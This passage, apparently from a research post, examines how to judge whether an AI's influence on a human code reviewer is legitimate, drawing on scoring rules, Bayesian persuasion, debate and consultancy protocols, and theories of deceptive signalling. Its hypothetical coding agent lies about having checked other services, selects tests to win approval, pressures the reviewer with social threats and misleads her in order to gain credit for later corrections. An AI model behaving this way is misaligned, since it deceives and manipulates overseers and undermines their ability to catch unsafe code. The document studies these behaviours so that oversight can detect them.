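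The AI may also influence the threshold. Suppose an agent tells the evaluator that the company can undo any deployment within a minute. If she believes this, an unsafe change will seem less harmful, and she may deploy when her credence that the code is safe is 0.8 instead of 0.95. She could then make a bad decision without any change in that credence. Using her new threshold to score the agent would reward it for lowering her standards. The weights should reflect the actual consequences of each kind of error, and the claim about undoing deployments should be among the scored propositions.

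### When beliefs change the facts

Levinstein assumes that neither a person's actions nor her credences affect whether the proposition is true. Taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather, and confidence in heads doesn't affect how the coin lands. He also assumes that people don't value having particular beliefs, such as the belief that their colleagues like them. He makes the assumptions about credences for simplicity, and they are reasonable for most facts about code that someone has already written.

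They are less reasonable for predictions about what will happen after a review. Suppose an agent warns the evaluator that a change will break the nightly reconciliation job, and her credence in a failure rises from 0.4 to 0.9. She asks the other team to update the job, they do, and nothing breaks. If the scored proposition is "the job will fail tonight", it turns out false and her Brier loss rises from 0.16 to 0.81. The agent gets a large penalty for a warning that prevented the failure. If the agent had instead reassured her, lowering her credence to 0.1, and the job had failed after she deployed the change, her Brier loss would have risen from 0.36 to 0.81, a smaller increase than the accurate warning caused.

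In this case the researcher can avoid the problem by scoring a claim that the evaluator's response can't affect, such as "this version of the change would break the job as it was on Monday". Running that version of the change with Monday's job in a copy of the system would show whether the claim is true. Such a claim is harder to find when the outcome depends on people. If an AI persuades a manager that a project will fail, she may withdraw its staff, and the researcher then can't observe whether the project would have failed if she had kept them.

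## What the evaluator's accuracy is compared with

A coding agent can make its evaluator more accurate most of the time without checking anything. Suppose 60% of the agent's changes are safe, and the evaluator starts every review with a credence of 0.6 that the change is safe. The agent always claims to have checked the other services but never does, and the claim raises her credence to 0.8. If the change is safe, her Brier loss falls from 0.16 to 0.04. If it is unsafe, her loss rises from 0.36 to 0.64. The false claim therefore has a positive gain in 60% of reviews, but its average gain is $0.6\times0.12-0.4\times0.28=-0.04$.

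An honest report can still make an evaluator less accurate. Suppose another agent runs a stress test that 90% of safe changes and 30% of unsafe ones pass, and always reports the result. An evaluator who knows these rates raises her probability that a change is safe from 0.6 to 0.82 after a pass and lowers it to 0.18 after a failure. The result makes her less accurate in 18% of reviews. When a safe change fails the test, the gain is −0.52, which is lower than any gain from the bluff. But the average gain over all reviews is +0.09.

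A single accuracy gain only shows whether one message happened to help. To judge the agent, a researcher needs many reviews to estimate the average gain from its way of speaking, which is the rule that determines what it writes in each situation. After ten reviews, the bluff still has about a one in six chance of showing a positive total gain, and the researcher would need about 100 to expect an average two standard errors below zero. The reviews also need a realistic mix of cases, because the bluff would look excellent in a test that used only safe changes.

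### Free information and the ideal listener

The stress test has a positive average gain under every strictly proper rule, and the reason is general. Let $p$ be the evaluator's credence before a message and $p_m$ her credence after message $m$, and write $L(q)$ for the loss of a credence $q$, which depends on the truth. Once she has received $m$ and updated by Bayes's rule, propriety means that she expects no other credence to have a lower loss than $p_m$. This includes her old credence, so

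$$E[L(p_m)\mid m]\le E[L(p)\mid m].$$

Multiplying each side by the probability of $m$ and adding up over all the possible messages gives

$$E[L(\text{new credence})]\le E[L(p)].$$

The right-hand side is the loss she expects if she hears nothing. So free information never raises her expected loss, and under a strictly proper rule it lowers that loss if at least one possible message would change her credence. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) states the same result for someone who already has some information and receives more.

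The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem about the value of information, which Wayne Myrvold later carried over to the value of beliefs. Building on techniques from Graham Oddie and Peter Brown, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved a closely related result, that updating by Bayes's rule has the lowest expected loss under a strictly proper scoring rule of all the plans a person could make for responding to evidence. Ignoring the evidence is one of those plans, so its expected loss can't be lower.

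With the Brier rule and a single yes-or-no proposition, the expected gain is the variance of her new credence:

$$\text{expected Brier gain}=\sum_m P(m)\,(p_m-p)^2.$$

For the stress test, this is $0.66\times(0.82-0.6)^2+0.34\times(0.18-0.6)^2$, or about 0.09. By this measure, a way of speaking is worth more the further it moves an ideal listener's probability up or down.

The expectations in the proof use the evaluator's own probabilities, so they predict her actual accuracy only if she is right about how the agent chooses its messages. Suppose 40% of an agent's changes break something in another service. The agent mentions such a problem 10% of the time, but she thinks it does so 90% of the time. It never writes anything false, so it never reports a problem that doesn't exist. When it mentions no problem, her credence that there is one falls from 0.4 to 0.06, although it should fall only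 to 0.375. She expects the explanations to have an average Brier gain of 0.20, but their actual average is −0.08. If she had known how often the agent leaves problems out, the same explanations would have had an average gain of 0.015.

The theorem also assumes that information is free, but reading an explanation always takes some time. The standard proof further assumes that the evidence is true and identifies which one of several non-overlapping possibilities holds. This last assumption often fails when an agent can choose which of several true facts to mention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Miriam Schoenfield showed that in such cases a person should plan to update on the fact that she received the evidence, not just on its content. For an evaluator, this means asking why the agent chose to mention the eleven tests that passed. The encyclopedia also reports a result by Catrin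 Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow that people who give extra weight to bad outcomes may sometimes do better, by their own standards, by refusing free information.

The theorem makes a negative average gain more informative to a researcher than a positive one. If an agent's explanations make an evaluator less accurate over hundreds of reviews, she has misjudged how the agent chooses what to write or is reasoning badly about it. A positive average from a competent evaluator shows little more than that the explanations contained some information, which even an agent working against her may provide.

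### A prosecutor who makes the judge more accurate

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how far a speaker can influence a listener who reasons perfectly and knows the speaker's motives. In their main example, a prosecutor wants to convict every defendant. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the courtroom judge convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report everything he finds.

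Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. This investigation incriminates a fraction $0.3+0.7\times3/7=0.6$ of all defendants. Half of those are guilty, so the judge's credence in guilt is exactly 0.5 and she convicts them. She is certain that the rest are innocent. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

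Her expected losses are as follows:

| | No investigation | Prosecutor's investigation | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Logarithmic loss | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Loss under the threshold rule for 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Defendants convicted | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong verdicts | 30% | 30% | 0% |

After the investigation, the judge's beliefs are more accurate than her earlier belief by both the Brier and the logarithmic rule. The threshold rule, which counts only the decisions she actually makes, gives a gain of zero, because she used to acquit 30 guilty defendants in every hundred and now convicts 30 innocent ones instead. By all three rules, she is less accurate than she would be with full disclosure.

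The zero follows from a result that Kamenica and Gentzkow prove. When a speaker has arranged the evidence in the way that suits him best, the listener ends up either certain or, in effect, indifferent between two actions. If the evidence incriminates the defendant, the judge's expected loss is the same whether she convicts or acquits, so the evidence hasn't helped her choose. If it clears the defendant, she acquits, as she would have done without it.

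The Brier gain still reflects a real improvement in the judge's information, because she can now identify 40% of defendants as certainly innocent. Suppose she also has to decide which suspects the police should keep watching, using a threshold of 0.2. Her expected loss falls from 0.14 to 0.06. At any threshold of 0.5 or more the gain is zero, so the whole Brier gain of 0.06 comes from decisions that require less certainty than a conviction. A researcher who uses the Brier rule credits the prosecutor for improving those decisions whether or not anyone will make them.

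An agent that selects the tests for its own code is in a similar position if it must show every result. Suppose 30% of its changes are safe and the evaluator deploys a change if her credence that it is safe is at least 0.5. The agent can get 60% of its changes deployed by choosing tests that every safe change and three in seven unsafe ones pass. If she requires a credence of 0.95, it must choose tests that every safe change but only about 2% of unsafe ones pass, and she deploys only 32% of its changes. Her average Brier loss is then 0.015 instead of 0.15. A demanding evaluator can therefore learn much more from the same self-interested agent, although the threshold rule for her own decision again gives a gain of zero.

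The prosecutor can't hide results, so his example is more favorable to the listener than many real reviews. In the usual model, as Kamenica (2019) explains in a review of this literature, the speaker commits in advance to a rule for what he will say in each situation. The outcome is the same if he instead publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which findings to reveal, provided the listener can verify what he reveals. An agent that runs tests in private and reports only the successes fits neither description.

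Language models can influence one another in a setting based on this theory, but the evidence doesn't show whether the listeners became more accurate. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models argue for claims from debate websites and similar sources to a small model, which gave its position on a seven-point scale. The most persuasive model, DeepSeek-R1, moved the listener an average of 0.23 points toward the claim with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. Reinforcement learning raised a much smaller model's three-round average from 0.21 to 0.38. Cheng and You also found that the larger models varied their messages more from round to round. They interpret this as strategic disclosure, but the evidence is weak because a model could also vary its wording without revealing anything new. The claims were mostly controversial opinions, so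 an accuracy gain couldn't be calculated from the listener's movements.

### One explanation, several baselines

Suppose the evaluator deploys at 0.5 and the agent has chosen its tests as the prosecutor would, so that her average Brier loss is 0.15. Colleagues who spend the same amount of time with the code, but never see the agent's tests, have an average loss of 0.12. A panel of engineers who read balanced briefing notes and discuss each change has an average loss of 0.08. The agent's influence then has four different gains:

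| Baseline | Average loss at the baseline | Gain from the agent's tests |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's earlier belief | 0.21 | +0.06 |
| Colleagues without the agent's tests | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| The panel | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Full disclosure | 0 | −0.15 |

The earlier belief is the easiest baseline to measure, since the researcher only has to ask the same person twice. But the difference between the two answers includes the effects of anything else that happened in between, not just the agent's effect. An evaluator who spends ten more minutes on a code change may notice a bug on her own or because of the researcher's questions. The agent may also have already influenced the earlier belief through its comments in the code or the title of the change.

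Randomly assigning people to a control group deals with these problems. The comparison gives an average for the group, because nobody can observe what one evaluator would have believed without the explanation. The researcher also has to decide what the control group does instead. It is harder to improve on the accuracy of people who spend the ten minutes running their own tests than of people who sit idle, and running tests is probably what the company's evaluators would have done without the agent.

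Sudhir and colleagues point out that an unaided evaluator is an especially weak baseline if the AI has information that she lacks. In some experiments, for example, the AI has read a story that the evaluator hasn't. Almost any message about the story will then improve her accuracy, and it isn't obvious how to separate that improvement from the merits of the procedure a researcher wants to test.

If the baseline evaluator has all the agent's information, the agent gets no advantage from merely knowing more. For an ideal listener, this baseline is the hardest to beat. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a person choosing between two free investigations should always choose the one that makes finer distinctions. But real evaluators may do worse with 10,000 lines of logs than with a good summary. A researcher could instead estimate what experts would conclude after studying all the logs for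 as long as they liked, but nearly every summary, even an honest one, would then fall short. It would be fairer to compare the agent's explanation with the best explanation of the same length. The prosecutor would still do badly, because a fully revealing investigation also has only two possible outcomes, "guilty" and "innocent", so he withheld information without saving the judge any reading.

### Informed deliberation as the standard

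On some subjects no one can supply true answers, so there is no loss to calculate. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares an AI's influence on political views with that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens states its views on some policies, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the policies in small groups, questions competing experts and then states its views again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who disagree about a policy can still agree that this is a legitimate way to change someone's mind.

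The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered 12 topics, including taxes, voting, energy and the behavior of chatbots. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each a topic and one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average. The others chatted with it about travel. This control was important because half of the topics concerned chatbots, and using one might itself have changed people's views about them.

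For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change of opinion after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively related, both for the questions about chatbots and for those about American politics, but not in the control group. The models had very similar effects. The spread of opinions narrowed in the polls. It widened slightly after the AI conversations, but not significantly more than in the control group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by about 0.3 points on an eleven-point scale in the polls and hardly changed after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may tell people what they want to hear more than human opponents do, but did not test this.

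So the average person moved in roughly the direction that deliberation would have moved her. This doesn't show that anyone's beliefs became more accurate. The averages can also match while many individuals move the wrong way, and an AI could appear to do worse because it gave people an important fact missing from the briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge the last problem and advise developers not to train models to match the polls. In a code review, where the truth is eventually known, deliberation would make more sense as a baseline than as a substitute for the truth. The researcher would score the panel's credences and the evaluator's by the same rule, as in the table above.

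### The same AI arguing the other side

A different comparison keeps the evaluator and the AI the same and changes the answer that the AI argues for. Forethought listed something similar among its measures for AI, under the name "asymmetric persuasion": how good a system is at persuading people of true things compared with persuading them of anything. Sudhir and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. The AI argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another, and its score in each run depends on how strongly the evaluator believes the answer it argued for. The agent score difference is

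$$\text{ASD}=\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}},$$

where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the evaluator's credence in the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is her credence in the false answer after the AI has argued for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is $\log0.8-\log0.6\approx0.29$. The two credences can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs. A positive difference means that an AI that wants the evaluator to agree with it does better by arguing for the truth.

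In the rounding example, the agent argued that the change was safe, and the evaluator ended with a credence of 0.8 in this falsehood. Suppose that, when assigned the other side, the agent describes the reconciliation job and leaves her with a credence of 0.9 that the change is unsafe. The agent score difference is $\log0.9-\log0.8\approx0.12$. The agent would have scored only slightly higher by telling the truth, because she is almost as easy to persuade of the falsehood.

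Sudhir and colleagues designed the agent score difference because they think evaluator accuracy is the wrong way to compare methods of supervising AI. Their main argument uses an imaginary method called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the evaluator believes it completely. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. If the figure were exactly 90%, an evaluator who started at 0.5 would reduce her average Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.10 by trusting the AI blindly. Judged by her accuracy, OpenTrust looks excellent, even though it involves no supervision. Its agent score difference is $\log1-\log1=0$, because the evaluator would believe a lie as completely as the truth.

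The same objection applies to less gullible evaluators, such as the one whose credences were 0.8 and 0.6. Her Brier loss is 0.04 if the AI argues for the truth and 0.36 if it argues for the falsehood. Her loss started at 0.25, so she becomes more accurate on average if the AI argues for the truth more than about 34% of the time. Her accuracy gain therefore depends on how honest the current AI is, which could change with the next model. The agent score difference stays at 0.29 as long as the arguments work as well as before.

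This objection is strong if the researcher wants to know whether a method of supervision would discourage lying, but weaker if she wants to know how an existing AI has affected its evaluators' accuracy, because that effect depends partly on how honest the AI actually is. For example, an evaluator who blindly trusts an AI that is right 90% of the time is more accurate than one who guesses.

The agent score difference can also be high when the AI has no influence. If an evaluator has a credence of 0.8 in the truth and ignores every argument, the difference is $\log0.8-\log0.2\approx1.39$. If she instead listens, and the AI can raise her credence in the truth to 0.9 or her credence in the falsehood to 0.5, the difference falls to $\log0.9-\log0.5\approx0.59$. Listening to an honest AI makes her more accurate, but it also makes lying more worthwhile. A researcher should therefore report the difference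 both for an evaluator who hears the AI and for one who hears nothing.

Sudhir and colleagues did this in a small 2025 experiment with 100 school mathematics problems, each with its correct answer and a plausible wrong one. A weaker model, GPT-4o mini, was the evaluator. Three stronger models argued for the answers. Two of them did so both with and without a calculator, which made five agents in all. To avoid infinite losses, the researchers used a Brier version of the measure, which simplifies to $2(p_{\text{true}}-p_{\text{false}})$ and can't exceed 2.

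| Method | Agent score difference | Evaluator's expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| One message for one answer | 1.23 | 0.34 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.55 to 0.63 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.14 to 0.16 |

The last column assumes that the agents argue for the truth more often when they gain more by doing so. Debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers, did best on both measures. Consultancy, in which one AI argued for a single answer and the evaluator could ask it questions, did far worse than no AI. The two measures can give different results. With one message, the incentive to tell the truth was practically the same as without an AI, but the evaluator's expected loss was 0.10 higher.

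The experiment is too small to settle which method is best. It used one evaluator model and easy problems, and Sudhir and colleagues describe it as a demonstration. Consultancy's poor result may also be partly due to the instructions. The consultants were told that their "sole goal" was to convince the evaluator and that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. In the other two methods, the models were told to make the strongest possible case, but not that correctness did not matter. Sudhir and colleagues attribute the poor result to the evaluator's questions, which they think made the evaluator easier to manipulate, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

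A more basic limit is that the models lied on instruction. If a model argues for a falsehood below its full ability, the agent score difference will be too high, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might argue much better. Averages also hide rare disasters. Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst differences as well, because a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the evaluator could cause serious harm.

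### Dividing the credit among several speakers

In a real review, the evaluator may hear from an agent, a testing tool and a colleague before she decides. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes a way to divide the credit for a shared forecast among its contributors. Under a "market scoring rule", anyone may change the current estimate. Once the outcome is known, each contributor receives the score of their estimate minus the score of the one it replaced. This amount can be negative, so contributors have to show beforehand that they can pay.

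A researcher can use the same rule to divide an accuracy gain among messages by recording the evaluator's credence after each message and using it as the baseline for the next. Suppose a change is unsafe, and the evaluator's credence that it is safe rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after the agent's explanation, then falls to 0.7 after a test log and to 0.2 after a colleague's warning.

| Message | Credence in "safe" afterwards | Brier loss afterwards | Credit |
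|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.6 | 0.36 | |
| Agent's explanation | 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
| Test log | 0.7 | 0.49 | +0.15 |
| Colleague's warning | 0.2 | 0.04 | +0.45 |

The credits add up to 0.32, which is the total gain from 0.6 to 0.2. They always add up in this way, because every loss between the beginning and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$(L_0-L_1)+(L_1-L_2)+\dots+(L_{n-1}-L_n)=L_0-L_n.$$

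Hanson's sponsor therefore pays only for the improvement from the first estimate to the last, however many people contributed. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) claims on this basis that a group costs no more than an individual. Under the logarithmic rule, the most the sponsor can expect to pay is proportional to the expected logarithmic loss of the starting estimate. For the courtroom judge, that loss is 0.61, the same as the value of full disclosure.

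Under this accounting, an agent gains nothing by creating an error in order to fix it. Suppose an agent raises the evaluator's credence in the unsafe change from 0.6 to 0.9 and then brings it back to 0.6. It loses 0.45 and then earns 0.45, for a net credit of zero. If it misleads her to 0.9 and then corrects her to 0.2, its net credit is 0.32, the same as if it had taken her straight from 0.6 to 0.2. But if the researcher counts only the improvements, the agent earns 0.77 by misleading her first. A company that rewarded its agents for corrections without penalizing them for errors would therefore give them an incentive to mislead people first.

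The credit for one message still depends on the order in which the evaluator receives the information. If the test log and the colleague's warning had revealed the same problem, whichever came first would have received most of the credit. Hanson's contributors also set the estimate themselves, while an agent can only influence the evaluator's estimate through what it writes. If she reacts too strongly to a careful message, the agent loses credit because of her mistake.

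The credit an agent loses by misleading the evaluator also no longer cancels the extra credit it gains by correcting her if someone else changes her credence in between. Suppose an agent raises her credence in the unsafe change from 0.6 to 0.8. A colleague who trusts the agent then reassures her too, raising it to 0.95. Finally, the agent reveals the problem, and her credence falls to 0.2. The agent loses 0.28 and gains 0.86, for a net credit of 0.58. An honest explanation at the start would have earned it only 0.32. The colleague's credit is −0.26, so the two credits still total 0.32, and the agent's extra credit comes entirely from the colleague it misled. A researcher can prevent this by letting nobody else speak between the agent's messages, but the test will then be less like an ordinary code review.

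## Whether an accuracy gain makes influence legitimate

An AI can make its evaluator more accurate by lying to her or less accurate by telling her the truth, so a measured gain in accuracy doesn't settle whether the influence was acceptable. The closest precedent for using a scoring rule to settle it comes from the study of animal signals. Fireflies probably don't intend to deceive anyone, so biologists and philosophers have looked for a definition of deception that depends on how a signal changes the receiver's probabilities and who benefits. Such a definition would also be useful for AI systems, whose intentions are hard to establish.

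### When a signal misleads

In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is also deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits its sender, but they think his definition of "misleading" is too broad. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so your probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). One of the two remaining cups is also empty, and your probability that the ball is under it has risen. By Skyrms's definition, what you saw was misleading, even though you only ruled out a false possibility.

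Under this definition, two misleading steps can also add up to an improvement. Suppose three states are equally likely and the first is the true one. A signal that shifts the probabilities to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) is misleading because it makes the second state, which is false, more probable. A further shift to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is misleading because it makes the third state, also false, more probable. Together, though, the two shifts raise the probability of the true state and lower the probability of both false ones.

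Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal is misleading if and only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate, meaning its accuracy gain is negative. They don't choose a scoring rule, because the usual ones give the same result for their examples.

Their main example, a game that Skyrms devised, shows how much the two definitions differ. In an imaginary species, a third of the females are terrestrial, a third amphibious and a third aquatic. A male can't tell them apart, so he relies on the female's signal to choose where to mate. The table lists the female's payoff first, then the male's.

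| Female | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. A male who receives the shared signal assigns probability 1/2 to each of the first two types and 0 to the third. He expects a payoff of 5 from land, 5 from water and 8 from the beach, so he chooses the beach. The female gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. The signal is therefore deceptive by Skyrms's definition. But the male's Brier loss has fallen from 0.67 to 0.50 and his logarithmic loss from 1.10 to 0.69, so by Fallis and Lewis's definition she hasn't misled him.

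Now suppose terrestrial and amphibious females have separate signals, but each uses the other's signal two times in nine. A male who receives the "terrestrial" signal then assigns probabilities of (7/9, 2/9, 0). If the female is amphibious, his Brier loss rises to 1.21 and his logarithmic loss to 1.50, and Fallis and Lewis count this as deception.

However, males are better informed on average when the females sometimes swap signals than when they share one. Their average Brier loss over all females is 0.23 with the swapped signals and 0.33 with the shared signal, because the separate signals are right most of the time. The males make the same choices in both cases, since the beach is still slightly better than land at probabilities of 7/9 and 2/9. So if a definition is applied to one signal at a time, a way of signaling can count as deceptive even though it informs receivers better than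 an innocent alternative.

Fallis and Lewis count a misleading signal as deceptive only if it benefits the sender, so that accidents don't qualify. If misleading signals help the sender, natural selection can make them more common. A developer's reward could likewise make an AI's misleading messages more common. Fallis and Lewis don't require harm to the receiver, because people tell white lies for the listener's own good.

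### The predatory firefly

The accuracy definition has the awkward result that a standard example of animal deception does not count as deceptive. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Once the males' responses have adapted to the frequency of this trick, the signal indicates only that some female is nearby. It raises the probabilities of a mate and of a predator by the same ratio, and it rules out only the false possibility that no female is there. Fallis and Lewis accept that this signal is sneaky but not deceptive.

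Even this result can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose the male's probabilities are 0.5 for nobody, 0.4 for a mate and 0.1 for a predator, and the signal changes them to 0, 0.8 and 0.2. If a predator sent the signal, his logarithmic loss falls by 0.69, but his Brier loss rises from 1.22 to 1.28, as in the earlier cases of eliminating a false answer.

Another approach locates the deception in the signal's meaning. *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021) accepts that the male learns something true, that he is facing either a mate or a mimic, and uses a new account of what signals mean to explain how the mimic still misleads him. *Propositional content in signalling systems* proposes that a signal means whatever it would indicate in the nearest stable arrangement where different situations have different signals. By this standard, the mating signal would plausibly mean "a mate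 is here", which is false when a predator sends it.

When an AI writes in English, nobody has to reconstruct what its messages mean. "I checked the other services" is false if the agent didn't check them, even if the evaluator has learned to ignore the sentence. If the evaluator does ignore it, the accuracy gain is zero, so a researcher who looks only at accuracy would miss the lie.

### Withholding information and striking a compromise

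Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, also think that statistical information is not enough to explain how a signal can be false. According to Fallis and Lewis, Shea and colleagues hold that a female who sends the signal shared by terrestrial and amphibious females is strategically withholding information, which is "quite distinct from deception". In Shea and colleagues' own example of deception, the signal lowers the receiver's probability for the true state from 3/4 to 1/2, and the accuracy definition also counts that signal as misleading.

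Whether withholding information looks harmful depends on the baseline. The shared signal improves the male's Brier score by 0.17 over his earlier belief, but his score is still 0.50 worse than if he knew everything. Every useful summary leaves something out, so for code reviews it is too strict to count preventing someone from becoming better informed as deception, as some writers do. But silence can mislead, as it did the evaluator who overestimated how often her agent mentioned problems in other services.

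Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues for judging the whole channel rather than individual signals. The sender and receiver jointly run this channel, which turns states of the world into actions, and he looks for channels that serve both well. In the mating game, one compromise is halfway between the best feasible outcome for females and the best one for males. The male goes to the beach with 70% of terrestrial females and 30% of amphibious ones, and otherwise goes where he prefers. The females can achieve this by signaling where he should go.

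The "beach" signal leaves the male with probabilities of (0.7, 0.3, 0). When an amphibious female sends it, his loss rises by 0.31 under the Brier rule, 0.11 under the logarithmic rule and 0.18 under the spherical rule. Both Skyrms's definition and Fallis and Lewis's therefore classify this signal as misleading, even though it belongs to an arrangement that a fair-minded designer might have chosen for both sides. Averaged over all females and signals, the arrangement lowers the male's Brier loss from 0.67 to 0.41.

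Martínez denies that this signal shows manipulation, though not that it is deceptive in Skyrms's sense. This is a good reason to judge an agent by its whole way of speaking. However, his example assumes that both sides' interests are worth serving. A company that uses an agent to write safe code has no reason to compromise with the agent's tendency to seek approval.

Other definitions of deception don't measure accuracy. Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests that a use of a signal is deceptive if it would undermine the signaling arrangement if it became more common. Gregory McWhirter suggests that a sender deceives by using a signal differently from other senders and benefiting from the difference. Both definitions fit an agent that writes "I checked the other services" without checking, when most agents write it only after checking. But McWhirter's definition would no longer apply if every agent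 wrote it without checking, because they would all be using it the same way. Fallis and Lewis make a similar objection with the swapped mating signals, which all the females use in the same way.

### More accurate beliefs by bad means

The theory of signals uses accuracy to determine when influence is deceptive, but making the evaluator more accurate may not be enough to make influence legitimate. Suppose a code change is safe and the evaluator has a credence of 0.6 that it is. The agent writes that the whole team is waiting for her and that people will remember who delayed the release. She wants the discomfort to end, so she convinces herself that the change is probably fine. Her credence rises to 0.8, which improves her Brier score by 0.12, although she has learned nothing about the code.

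A defender of the accuracy test can answer some cases like this by measuring more. If an agent uses a false argument for a true conclusion, scoring the premises as well as the conclusion can reveal the false beliefs the argument caused. Pressure may not cause false beliefs about the code, but the researcher can measure its average effect across many changes. If 60% of changes are safe and the agent applies the same pressure every time, the average gain is −0.04, the same as for the agent that always falsely claims to have checked the other services.

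This defense fails if the agent applies pressure only when it knows that a change is safe. The evaluator's credence then rises to 0.8 for the safe changes and stays at 0.6 for the unsafe ones. Her average gain is +0.07, and she never becomes less accurate. If she had noticed the pattern, she could reasonably treat the pressure as evidence that the change is safe, but she hasn't, and is only reacting to discomfort. An accuracy gain is therefore not enough to make influence legitimate, unless accuracy is all that matters about how someone influences her.

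The pressure is also a practical problem, because the company asks her to review the code as a check on the agent. If she approves changes whenever the agent pushes hard enough, her approval reflects the agent's opinion rather than her own. As with the blind trust in OpenTrust, she stays accurate only while the agent is careful.

### Less accurate beliefs by good means

Honest influence can also have a negative gain. Suppose the agent searches all of the company's code for the old rounding function, finds no other uses and reports this accurately. The nightly reconciliation job does use the function, but it builds the function's name at runtime, so the search misses it. The evaluator's credence that no other service depends on the old rounding rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The Brier gain is −0.45, even though the agent gave her relevant evidence and she responded to it sensibly.

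The researcher could again look at the average gain, because a good search will usually make the evaluator more accurate. But honest reports can have a negative average gain if the evaluator misreads them. Suppose again that 40% of changes break something in another service and that the agent finds only one in ten of these problems, but now says so clearly in every report. The evaluator starts with a credence of 0.4 that there is a problem, ignores the warning and treats an empty search as proof that there is none. When the search finds a problem, she becomes certain of it. Her average gain is −0.12, although it would have been slightly positive if she had taken the warning into account.

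So influence can be honest without a positive gain, either on one message or on average. The negative average still matters to the company, which could put the warning at the top of the report or train the evaluator to use it. If the agent can tell that she keeps making this mistake and could easily prevent it, its reports seem less honest, because honesty arguably requires some effort to make sure the listener understands.

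### Judging the means

The main alternative to judging influence by its results is to judge it by its methods. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to undermine people's ability to make their own decisions.

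On this view, pressuring the evaluator is wrong even if she ends up with a true belief, because it doesn't respect her ability to think for herself. El-Sayed and colleagues adopt a common philosophical position that manipulation always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. They also accept that rational persuasion can end badly. For example, someone might give good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal without knowing the child is allergic to an ingredient.

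*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* uses the same distinction, measuring an AI's methods separately from its effects. Another language model checked the responses of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in conversations about public policy for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when researchers told it to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it a hidden persuasive goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

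This large difference in methods often had no significant effect on how many participants changed their minds or behavior. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and maligning other people or groups with more. These are only correlations, and the study did not measure whether the changes made anyone more accurate. Still, the results suggest that counting manipulative techniques is a poor way to predict how much an AI will influence people.

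The list of techniques can also miss serious problems. In the rounding example, the agent called its change "self-contained" when another service depended on the old rounding. This false statement contains no threat, flattery or social pressure, and doesn't clearly match any of the eight techniques. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is broader and could cover it as misrepresentation, but only someone who knew about the reconciliation job could recognize that the statement was false. Judging an AI's methods therefore sometimes still requires true answers. The list could also produce false alarms, because an accurate warning that customers will receive wrong invoices might look like an appeal to fear.

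Real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites scientific evidence for exercise while also shaming a client about his body. They also note that people disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden and whether relying on intuition is irrational. An evaluator who trusts an agent because of its good record is taking a mental shortcut, but it may be a sensible one.

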